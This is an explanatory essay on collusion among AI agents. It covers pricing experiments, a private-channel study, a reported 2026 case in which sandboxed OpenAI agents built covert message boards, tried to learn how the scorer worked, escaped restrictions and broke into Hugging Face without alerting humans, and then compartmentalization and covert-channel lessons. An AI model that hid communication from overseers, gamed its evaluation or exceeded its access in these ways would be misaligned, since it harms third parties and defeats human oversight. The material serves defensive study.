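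Other results only partly fit the theory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that had a discount factor of 0.95 with one that cared only about immediate profit. The impatient agent undercut its rival, and high prices became harder to sustain, as the theory predicts. But when Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. That instruction is a weak test, though, because it is consistent with a discount factor of 0.99.

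*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices near the monopoly level in some set-ups and at the competitive level in others. In the competitive set-ups, agents worked from summarized price histories and could see their rivals' prices, and both features appeared to make high prices harder to coordinate. The theory predicts this effect for summaries, which can leave out who cut prices and when, but it predicts that visible prices would make coordination easier. Experiments with people offer one possible explanation. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found in 1999 that markets became more competitive when participants could see their rivals' output and profits, because some of them copied whoever was doing best.

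Agents may also be able to collude in a new market without any record of the old one. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with prompts optimized for profit. These prompts contained rules such as keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller and avoiding ties. The agents also kept prices stable, and coordinated better, in markets not used in the optimization. Because the rules are in the prompt, erasing the price history would not remove them.

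Sellers can reach high prices without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) considers a seller whose algorithm learns from past results to do about as well as the best fixed price. If a second seller chooses prices that earn it a good profit against this algorithm, prices end up close to the monopoly level. This happens even if the second seller never reacts to what the first one does, and so cannot punish it. The learning algorithm needs a memory of its own results, but neither seller needs a record of who kept to an agreement.

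Agents that can talk may collude more openly. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although their only stated goal was to maximize profit. One seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next cycle and that nobody undercut that price.

### Agents with nothing to enforce

The theory of cartels assumes that each member wants to cheat, but agents that care about the same outcome have no reason to. In the example with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, two colluding agents get 6 between them, and only 5 if one defects. If both want the highest total, each will collude even in a single round, without punishment or memory of the past. This could apply to copies of one model that picked up the same unwanted goal in training.

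Such agents would still have to settle on the same plan, but copies of one model may manage this without exchanging messages. Suppose two agents check invoices, and a faulty invoice gets paid only if both approve it. To let one of ten faulty invoices through, they must pick the same one without discussing it. If they choose at random, they pick the same one 10% of the time. If their model picks a particular invoice 70% of the time and the other nine equally often, two copies agree 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)² = 50% of the time. Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Copies of a model do not need that expectation, since they may have the same tendencies. The matching wrong answers that Kim, Garg and colleagues found suggest that different models could also coordinate this way, though less reliably.

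Copies that do care only about their own payoffs might still collude in a single round if each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose an agent believes its copy will make the same choice with probability *r*. Colluding gives it an average payoff of 3*r*, and defecting gives it *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Colluding is better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

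Separating the memories of such agents would do little to stop them from colluding. Giving the invoice checks to different models, or rechecking some invoices at random, would be more useful.

### A private channel inside a cooperative team

Agents can also collude within a team that is supposed to work together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether a private shared memory encourages this. In one of its environments, agents represent software engineers who divide up a list of tasks. Each agent is told its own skills and available hours. The agents discuss the tasks over several rounds on a public blackboard, and then each claims one task or none. The team scores more for completing many high-priority tasks and loses points for costly work and duplicate claims.

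The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the blackboard. The channel kept its messages, so it was a small memory that only those two agents shared. Even if operators don't build such a channel on purpose, agents can find or make one, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up message boards in 2026. In the unprompted condition, the two agents had the same instructions as everyone else, with no hint that they should collude. In the prompted condition, the researchers told them they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximize its joint reward. A control group had only the public blackboard.

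One measure of collusion, the coalition advantage, is based on the agents' actions. An agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair. If the pair could have gained 2 points each and the others 5 points each, the coalition advantage is 3. The other measure is based on the agents' messages, which GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 5 for evidence of collusion. It used three sets of questions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

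The table shows how many of the 19 models scored higher than in the control group. For the conversation, it counts only increases of at least one point.

| Condition | Higher coalition advantage | Higher conversation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private channel, no prompt to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel, prompt to collude | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is close to what chance would produce. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to go up as down, so 11 or more would go up 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time.

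The paper's significance tests are consistent with this. Without a prompt, the coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19 (*p* = 0.25). The conversation score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so this increase is unlikely to be chance. The abstract reports that most models tend to collude when they have the channel, but the tests support this only for what the agents wrote, not for their actions.

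A half-point increase is also hard to interpret. On one of the scales, a score of 1 means very weak hints of collusion, and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates. The researchers wanted all the agents to do this. On 36 transcripts that three people had rated, the judge model's ranking matched theirs fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (a correlation of 0.67), but less well on whether agents had tried to influence or manipulate others (0.37 and 0.42).

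Some models may still gain from a private channel without a prompt. Nakamura and colleagues retested GPT-4.1-mini, which had shown a large effect, on 50 random set-ups instead of 10. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers call this exploratory because they picked the model after seeing its earlier result, and the 50 set-ups seem to include the original 10. If the effect is real, it would be easy to miss in the messages, since the conversation score rose by only 0.13.

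Some agents, by contrast, made written plans to collude but then chose actions that did not help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper." Two Kimi-K2 agents prompted to collude gained little even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else. They did not take the better tasks that were available.

The experiment cannot show whether secrecy made a difference. The private channel hid the pair's messages but also gave them more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate these effects. A useful control would give the pair an extra channel that everyone else could read. The agents also made only one set of decisions, so none of them could punish a defector later, and the results do not test the theory that a record of past behaviour holds a coalition together. The prompted pairs did not need such a record because the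 researchers had given both agents the same goal.

The success of collusion also depended on what the colluders controlled. In a hospital environment, most agents ran a department, and one distributed supplies among the departments. Coalitions that included the supply agent achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of department agents, which had fewer ways to affect the outcome. An operator with limited monitoring time might therefore start with the agents that control shared resources.

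Monitoring the private channel greatly reduced the average benefit of collusion. In 40 paired runs with prompted GPT-5.4-mini agents, a monitor running the same model read the pair's messages and posted any sign of a coalition on the public blackboard. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.71 to 6.06, so the true effect could be small or very large. The monitor's task was also easy, because it was directed to the right channel and the agents had instructions to collude. Every pair had those instructions, so the test did not measure how often the monitor would accuse agents that were only cooperating.

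A common memory can also work against colluders. In a meeting-scheduling environment, several agents repeated the false claim that another agent was away all week. The agents they were trying to mislead believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When every agent had a read-only record of the absent agent's true availability, those agents believed it in none of 40. The colluders sent about as many false messages as before, but the others could now check them.

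## What happened when agents meant to be isolated found a common place to write?

Nakamura and colleagues built the private channel their agents used. In 2026, agents at OpenAI made their own channels in an internal store of software packages and on public wikis. These agents had private memories, and OpenAI had not intended them to communicate with one another.

### How a package store became a message board

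ExploitGym tests how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI ran every agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so the sandboxes all used one internal package repository, which did not separate its users' activity. Each agent could find whatever the others had caused the repository to store, which made it a covert channel, as defined earlier, between all the agents.

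Agents had discovered this two months before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a missing file and left a note asking others to upload it. Agents in training also left notes in shared services for their own later use, or to test a system. Other agents found such notes, inferred that other agents were present, and started using the same place to collaborate, so notes written for private use became shared memory.

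On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the repository with an empty one after heavy use by agents had brought it down, which erased the messages. The tests resumed the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents had set up a new board. That evening another agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, started a second board without knowing about the first, and the second became the main one. OpenAI explains that agents still tended to write there because the model had trained while the earlier board existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

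In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published their report. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. From 8 to 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents could often understand clipped messages with almost no context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

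Agents with hard tasks were much more likely to use the board. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness could not yield the flag. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the other 700. Some of the difference may arise because agents stop once they solve their task and submit the answer, while stuck agents keep exploring. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board, and the case is little evidence of what agents with solvable tasks would do.

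### The board as memory

The sandboxes sometimes crashed and reset to an earlier state, which also reset the agents' private memory but left the messages on the board intact. Agents began backing up their notes there, and one agent read messages it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board, so storing notes there helped, but only modestly. An agent lost far more when its run ended, because it lost its private memory as well.

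About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent then didn't inspect some of the code because its predecessor already had.

The newcomer became a central coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, with its share falling from about a fifth on 9 July to a twentieth by 11 July. Agents that took its assignments often handed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it, but the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Although OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other, they formed a network somewhere between a star and a mesh.

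The agents also ran into ordinary problems of shared memory. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and agents began setting up personal mailboxes to avoid reading all of it. Anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, agents started signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day, although one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

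The common record was of limited use without agents to act on it, but it could still help later agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and activity fell sharply. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.

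Some experiments would have been impossible without the board. ExploitGym scores an agent after it has submitted its answer and stopped running, so a lone agent cannot observe the scoring. Agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. Many attempts failed, but on 11 July, an attempt that several other agents had helped prepare revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

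Other agents risked their own runs to test an idea. One volunteered to try to force a reset and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, others concluded that the damage was permanent. The test had ended the volunteer's chance of passing, and they warned everyone on the board not to repeat it.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although cartel theory would predict it, because each agent could use the others' results without risking anything itself. They also found only a few explicit trades. The agents often reasoned about helping their "peers", which makes them look more like agents with a common goal than members of a cartel. Still, the record of who had promised what had some influence. When one agent tried to put off a risky test it had agreed to run, another used the board to press it to keep its promise, and the first agent appears to have given in.

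Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. For the experiments on scoring, this is true almost by definition. For the rest it is a judgement, because nobody ran the same tests with a repository that kept the agents apart. Agents could start looking for ways around their restrictions without a board. OpenAI describes one that tried to reach the internet on 8 May, before the first request for help. Despite cooperating, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer by 13 July.

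### A mistake that hundreds of agents worked on

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the correct flags and could have passed by submitting them, without deceiving the scorer. But they had concluded from the paper that describes ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a check. PHASEONE10841 passed the belief on to its successor as a known fact, with the scorer labelled "strict causal". From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board went into ways of fooling the supposed check.

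The attack grew out of this work. Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data, and the agents were looking there for records that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent posted login credentials it had found exposed online. Early the next day, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another posted a working copy of the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join. About 700 agents took part, and they broke into parts of the company's production systems and copied private code and data. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it as a reason. An AI model classified the reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work closely.

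Isolation would probably not have prevented the mistake. The task instructions warned that other approaches would fail, and each agent could have drawn the same conclusion from the same paper, just as three agents can copy one misprinted price. The mistake did more harm with the board, because hundreds of agents divided up the work that seemed to follow from it. Agents kept adding plans based on the mistaken belief, and the board had no results that could have corrected them, because an agent that submitted its flag stopped running before it could report whether it had passed.

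Mistakes about resets were easier to correct on the same board, because every real reset gave agents something new to report. Agents first blamed the resets on programs running out of memory, but gave up this theory when others reported resets without a memory shortage. When one agent claimed that resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next wave, others quickly showed that it was wrong. A later forecast did more harm, because agents sped up their plans to prepare for a wave that did not come. Evidence also made mistakes easier to correct in the cascade calculation.

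### Agents that objected

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack. This figure leaves out agents that found the board and soon left, and some of the agents that joined may have helped only briefly.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues describe only one outright refusal, in which an agent concluded in its private reasoning that another was doing something malicious and decided to stay out of it. The attack went on without that agent. Another agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

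An objection on the board itself had more effect. One agent had obtained someone else's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the plan. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one that had posted the Hugging Face credentials, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

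Vetoes did not always work this well. One agent announced a riskier step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead because nobody had replied.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the board instead. Diffusion of responsibility, which Srinivasan and colleagues studied in authorized teams, may partly explain this, but the case cannot show whether agents working alone would have been more likely to report.

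All these findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the material for Wijk and colleagues. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often took the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The agents' conduct may therefore have been worse than it appears, and the searches could also have missed refusals.

### The same behaviour on public wikis

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) reported finding about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it.

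The agents had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five, against the clock. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and about 43 minutes of waiting time, when it could prepare without knowing what would come next. It then had as little as 65 seconds for later questions. An agent with only a private memory would have to find each answer in that time, but one with access to the wiki might only have to copy it. The agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions.

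The table combines the timeline by Von Arx and colleagues with dates from OpenAI's report and Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Public wikis | OpenAI's package repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–12 May | Agents first try to edit a wiki | An agent posts the first request for help |
| 24 May | Agents start posting useful links on DSEwiki | |
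| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up | |
| 16 June | Agents start messaging one another and make about 13,000 edits in a week | |
| 21–22 June | Visits from OpenAI addresses begin, and the edits stop a day later | |
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to the message board and let the test continue |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last few edits | |
| 6–8 July | | OpenAI empties the repository, and agents start new boards |
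| 11–13 July | | Agents break into Hugging Face |

On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ. A shared history is no longer easy to clean if agents keep copying its entries to other pages.

According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, agents posted on DSEwiki under 3,700 different names they had given themselves. They averaged fewer than five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the July board. If the names correspond roughly to agents, they used the wiki mostly to leave and pick up answers, and the July board for longer collaborations.

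Von Arx and colleagues could see the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they had to infer the agents' motives from the posts. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing, or how many agents passed because they had read an answer. They believe OpenAI discovered and stopped the activity, because the edits ended a day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. They also think these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

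Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, the day after the findings came out, that the agents were its own. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). There are probably more than the 18,000 posts, because Fortune (2026) reported within days that researchers had found agents' posts on at least 12 more sites.

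It is still unclear how so many agents chose the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about it in training, which then led later agents to it. This is conjecture, but OpenAI's explanation of the July board is similar, since that model had trained while an earlier board was in use. If Willison is right, agents that start with empty private memories can still share a meeting place through their model's weights, and clearing the memory stores would not prevent this.

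### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package repository from the environment where its research agents run. It now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these agents can still reach. This last change is the most relevant to shared memory, but OpenAI does not specify whether each run will get its own copy of these services. If runs share a copy, agents could still use it to pass messages to each other, even if it had no connection to the outside.

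The company is also training agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. It has extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert might not have been enough, since on 27 June staff had already linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board and decided the test could continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

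## What does compartmentalization achieve in intelligence and security practice?

OpenAI's decision to separate the services its agents use is a form of compartmentalization, which means giving each party only the information its task needs. Intelligence services have long done this with people, and they also use related practices that serve different purposes. A rule that limits how much a traitor can reveal may not help find the traitor, and rules for either purpose may not stop two employees from stealing together.

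### Limiting what one person can give away

Under the need-to-know principle, employees can see a secret only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Intelligence services put their most sensitive secrets into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers.

Suppose a service has 100 informants and 20 officers, and each officer has a 1% chance of being a traitor. If every officer knows every informant, one traitor can betray all 100. If only two officers know each informant and the work is evenly divided, a traitor can betray ten. Each informant's risk of betrayal also falls from 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) to 2% (1 − 0.99²).

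The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, had access to far more than one compartment. His job was to check Soviet operations for signs of betrayal, so he could see every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. He admitted passing on information about more than a hundred cases (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*, 1994), and ten of the CIA's sources were executed.

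In January 1986, the division responsible for Soviet operations sharply reduced the number of people with access to new cases, and those cases appeared to survive. The restrictions may have helped, but Ames had also left for language training a few months earlier and moved to Rome that July. The improvement later led some officials to conclude that the cause of the losses was no longer a problem, but Ames went on spying for another eight years.

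### Tracing a leak

Compartments can also help investigators find a traitor by letting them compare lists of who knew each leaked secret. In an organisation of 1,000 people where a random fifth know each secret, one leak leaves 200 suspects. After three leaks, an innocent person has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of being on all three lists, so about eight innocent people remain under suspicion. After five leaks, there is a 73% chance that only the traitor remains. But if the same 200 people know every secret, all 200 remain suspects however many secrets leak.

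In the Ames case, investigators had suspected Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who fled to the Soviet Union in 1985. Access records first helped to show that he could not account for all the losses. By 1988 investigators had counted 16 compromised sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six.

In 1991, a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 CIA employees who had access to the compromised cases. It chose 29, including Ames, for priority attention, and members admitted that they relied more on judgment than on rigorous method. A colleague had already reported in 1989 that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. In 1992, the team obtained his bank records and found that many large deposits matched his meetings with a Soviet embassy official.

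Access records therefore narrowed the search, but investigators identified Ames through his finances. He was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team investigated, so it could not compare his with the others'. Unexplained wealth could also mislead investigators, who had earlier spent a year on another employee whose money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance.

A list of who may read a document also doesn't show who has read it. When the FBI searched Ames's office in 1993, it found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his job. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended a detailed, automated record of the access granted to each employee and better ways to audit what employees did on computers.

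Another way to trace a leak is to give each suspect a slightly different copy of a document. Three phrases with two possible wordings each make 2³ = 8 distinct copies. If the text appears in a newspaper, its wording shows whose copy it came from. The method fails if the leaker paraphrases the text, or if two recipients compare their copies and remove the differences.

Investigators also have to keep secrets from suspects, which can slow them down. The CIA kept its first team to four people partly to avoid alerting a possible traitor. In 1991, Ames took a lie-detector test before the examiner had seen the results of a background check that raised questions about his spending and his contacts with Soviet officials. Before Ames joined one unit, its head heard only vague warnings about him, and the job gave Ames access to records of American double-agent operations.

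### Requiring more than one person

Separation of duties makes a dishonest act depend on several people. In an accounts department, for example, one employee orders goods and another approves the payment, so a false order is paid only if both cooperate or the second is careless. The two-person rule requires two people to authorise the same act, such as launching a nuclear weapon. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt and their decisions are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 10,000.

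Neither practice requires secrecy. The two people may know exactly the same things and be able to watch each other, which often makes the check stronger. An operator can therefore require two agents to approve an action without separating their memories.

Economists have studied whether dividing information among supervisors makes them harder to corrupt. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks and means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can reduce their opportunities to collude with the firm they regulate.

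In a simplified example, two tests might each find that a factory is polluting. The owner saves €120,000 if neither finding comes out, but only €20,000 if only one does. Hiding the only bad finding is worth €100,000 to the owner, while hiding one of two is worth €20,000. An inspector who runs both tests knows which situation the owner is in and can set the bribe accordingly. To keep this inspector honest, the state must offer a reward of at least €100,000.

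An inspector who runs only one test does not know what the other test found. If the other inspector reports honestly, the largest bribe the owner is sure to accept is €20,000, so the state can keep both inspectors honest with much smaller rewards. But an inspector willing to risk a refusal could demand €100,000 and report the finding if the owner says no. The state would then need to offer a reward of about €100,000 again. Laffont and Martimort rule out this strategy by assuming that regulators make only offers that the firm will accept whatever its characteristics.

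### How conspirators use compartments

Need-to-know also protects conspirators from investigators. In a clandestine organisation made up of cells, members know the others in their own cell but few people outside it. A captured member of a 30-person group could name 29 others if everyone knew one another, but an ordinary member could name only four if the group were split into six cells of five.

Secrecy makes it harder to work together, though, and the companies that fixed prices in the 1950s American heavy electrical equipment industry had to balance secrecy against coordination. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. In the 1993 study under review, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed who communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, those in switchgear, transformers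 and turbines.

Baker and Faulkner found that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than efficiency. Laboratory experiments had suggested that groups do simple tasks most efficiently when messages pass through one central person. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies involved relatively little information, yet their networks were decentralized. The turbine conspiracy had to handle more information, and its network was more centralized. Participants with more direct contacts were more likely to be convicted, presumably because more people could testify against them. The study covers only three conspiracies in one industry, and investigators had discovered all three, so it cannot show how the most successful conspiracies were organized.

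Ames and his handlers made a similar trade-off. In Rome, he handed over documents at meetings. After he returned to Washington in 1989, he left packages at hidden sites and signalled with chalk marks on a mailbox. This made contact harder to observe, but the sites held fewer documents and less cash, and he complained to his handlers that "it was easier to simply hand over cables". The meetings that investigators matched to his bank deposits were his earlier, more open ones.

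### Rules that a computer can enforce

Computer scientists turned several of these practices into formal rules. The best known come from a model for protecting secrets that Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to develop in *Secure Computer Systems*. Each document and each user has a security level. Users may not read anything above their level, and a program working with secrets may not write to a lower level. Sandhu calls these rules the simple-security property and the \*-property, or star-property, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*.

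In the bus team, the city's maximum price might be secret while manufacturers prepare their bids. The agent that writes the public tender page must not read this price, and an agent that has read it must not write to the page. Without the restriction on writing, an agent could reveal the price by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The restriction also blocks harmless messages, so a real organisation needs a trusted person or program to decide what can be made public.

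Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in 1977 to protect reliability instead of secrecy. In his strict version, a program may not read data less reliable than itself or write to anything more reliable. If the city's official cost table is highly reliable and web pages are not, no agent may both read web pages and edit the table. This would keep the misread bus price and a planted instruction out of the table, but it would also keep out correct prices from the web until something trusted had checked them.

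A system can use both sets of rules together, but it then needs to label each document separately for secrecy and reliability. If it always treated the most secret documents as the most reliable, Bell and LaPadula's rules would stop information from moving down and Biba's would stop it from moving up, so agents at different levels couldn't exchange anything.

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published a rule for conflicts of interest that bases a consultant's access on what they have already read, not on a fixed level of trust. For example, a consultant may start with the confidential file of any one of three rival bus makers, but may not then open the other two. The consultant may still read an insurance company's files because it does not compete with the bus makers.

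These rules all apply to routes that a system's designers have identified. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let someone else's program process private data without leaking it to the program's owner. The program might store the data until its owner returns, write it to a file or send a message. It might also encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or signal another program by varying how heavily it uses the computer.

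A program that can only read a file can still use it to send a message if the system prevents other programs from writing to a file while it is being read. The sending program opens the file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. The receiving program tries to open the same file for writing, and reads a 1 if the attempt fails or a 0 if it succeeds. With two more files to coordinate their timing, the programs can exchange a long message without changing the contents of any file.

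Lampson concluded that a confined program must not keep any memory between calls. Also forbidding it to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he considered this impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. An easier option is to limit how much information can pass through a covert channel. At one bit per hour, a program would need almost 11 days to leak a 256-bit encryption key. If the customer changes the key every week, the program can leak at most 168 bits of each key.

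A slow channel protects long secrets better than it prevents collusion. Two agents need to send only four bits to agree on which of ten faulty invoices to approve.

Lampson used "covert channel" more narrowly than most people do today. He put stored data in a separate category, which would include the notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package repository. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who argued that designers could close storage channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels in Lampson's sense would slow the system unreasonably. By this reasoning, designers could have closed the channel that OpenAI's agents used with little loss of efficiency, once somebody had recognised the repository as a channel.

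### Information that did not reach the people who needed it

The 9/11 Commission documented how keeping information too separate can leave investigators without facts they need. On 11 June 2001, three months before the attacks, analysts from the CIA and FBI met FBI investigators in New York and showed them surveillance photographs from a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. The CIA analyst knew that Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the men under surveillance, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody asked the analyst, and he did not volunteer the information. He later said that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

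The FBI analyst had reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the investigators already knew about from an earlier case. The reports carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission, so she withheld this information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July. He and Hazmi were among the hijackers.

When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar in late August, the same analyst told an experienced criminal investigator that he could not take part and had to destroy his copy of the request. She was mistaken, because the investigator could have searched under an existing case, and the agency that produced the restricted information had approved its release to him. The FBI instead gave the search to someone who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and who had 30 days to begin.

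Part of the damage therefore came from confusion about the rules rather than the rules themselves. The Federation of American Scientists describes a study by the Commission's staff that also rejected an attempt to blame the failure on Justice Department memoranda from 1995. Officials also had an incentive to be cautious, because they could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

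The Commission knew in hindsight which facts mattered, but wider sharing would also have given investigators many irrelevant ones. The Commission acknowledged that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find the two men in time. Because it was investigating a failure to share, its examples cannot show how many secrets the same restrictions protected.

The 9/11 Commission pointed out that need-to-know assumes someone can know in advance who will need the information, an objection that does not depend on hindsight. An orchestrator makes the same assumption when it decides what to tell each agent before any of them starts work. If the searcher's notes on bus batteries turn out to affect the analyst's cost estimate, neither the orchestrator nor the analyst may know to ask for them.

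The Commission proposed separating facts from the details of how an agency had obtained them. Many people could then see the facts, and anyone who needed more could ask for it, which would leave a record. After the Ames case, the Senate committee had recommended almost the opposite, that the CIA restrict access to officers who absolutely needed it. But both wanted better records of access, which help to trace a leak however many people can read a document.

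### From officers to agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes ways to apply human safeguards to AI agents. An operator could give agents different but overlapping views of a situation, withhold full conversation histories and shared memory, and regularly change which agents work together. The paper also proposes that the people who train agents to perform well should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. These proposals are mostly untested.

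Need-to-know works much the same way for agents as for people, because an agent cannot pass on a document it has never received or learned about. Access records could work better for agents than for people. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging everything that agents read from and write to memory, along with their messages and actions. A complete log would show which agent had opened a document, whereas the CIA had to reconstruct much of that information years later through interviews. Logging would miss any information that passed through a route nobody had thought to record.

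Agents can also be reset. A consultant who has read one bus maker's plans cannot forget them, but an operator can erase an agent's context and memory before giving it a rival's file. This achieves the purpose of Brewer and Nash's rule as long as no notes remain elsewhere.

Investigators delayed testing Ames until his next routine examination was due, so as not to alert him. With an AI agent, they can save its state and question a copy while the original keeps working. They can also replay an episode with one message removed to see whether two agents still act together. If the agents do, they may have another channel, or they may just be responding alike because they were trained similarly. Idowu and colleagues consider telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring agents.

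Similar training also weakens the two-person rule. Suppose each of two agents has a 1% chance of approving a harmful action. If they are copies of one model that react identically in half of all cases and independently in the rest, both approve it about 0.5% of the time (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.01%), compared with 0.01% if their decisions were fully independent. Using different models should help, but different models also make some of the same mistakes.

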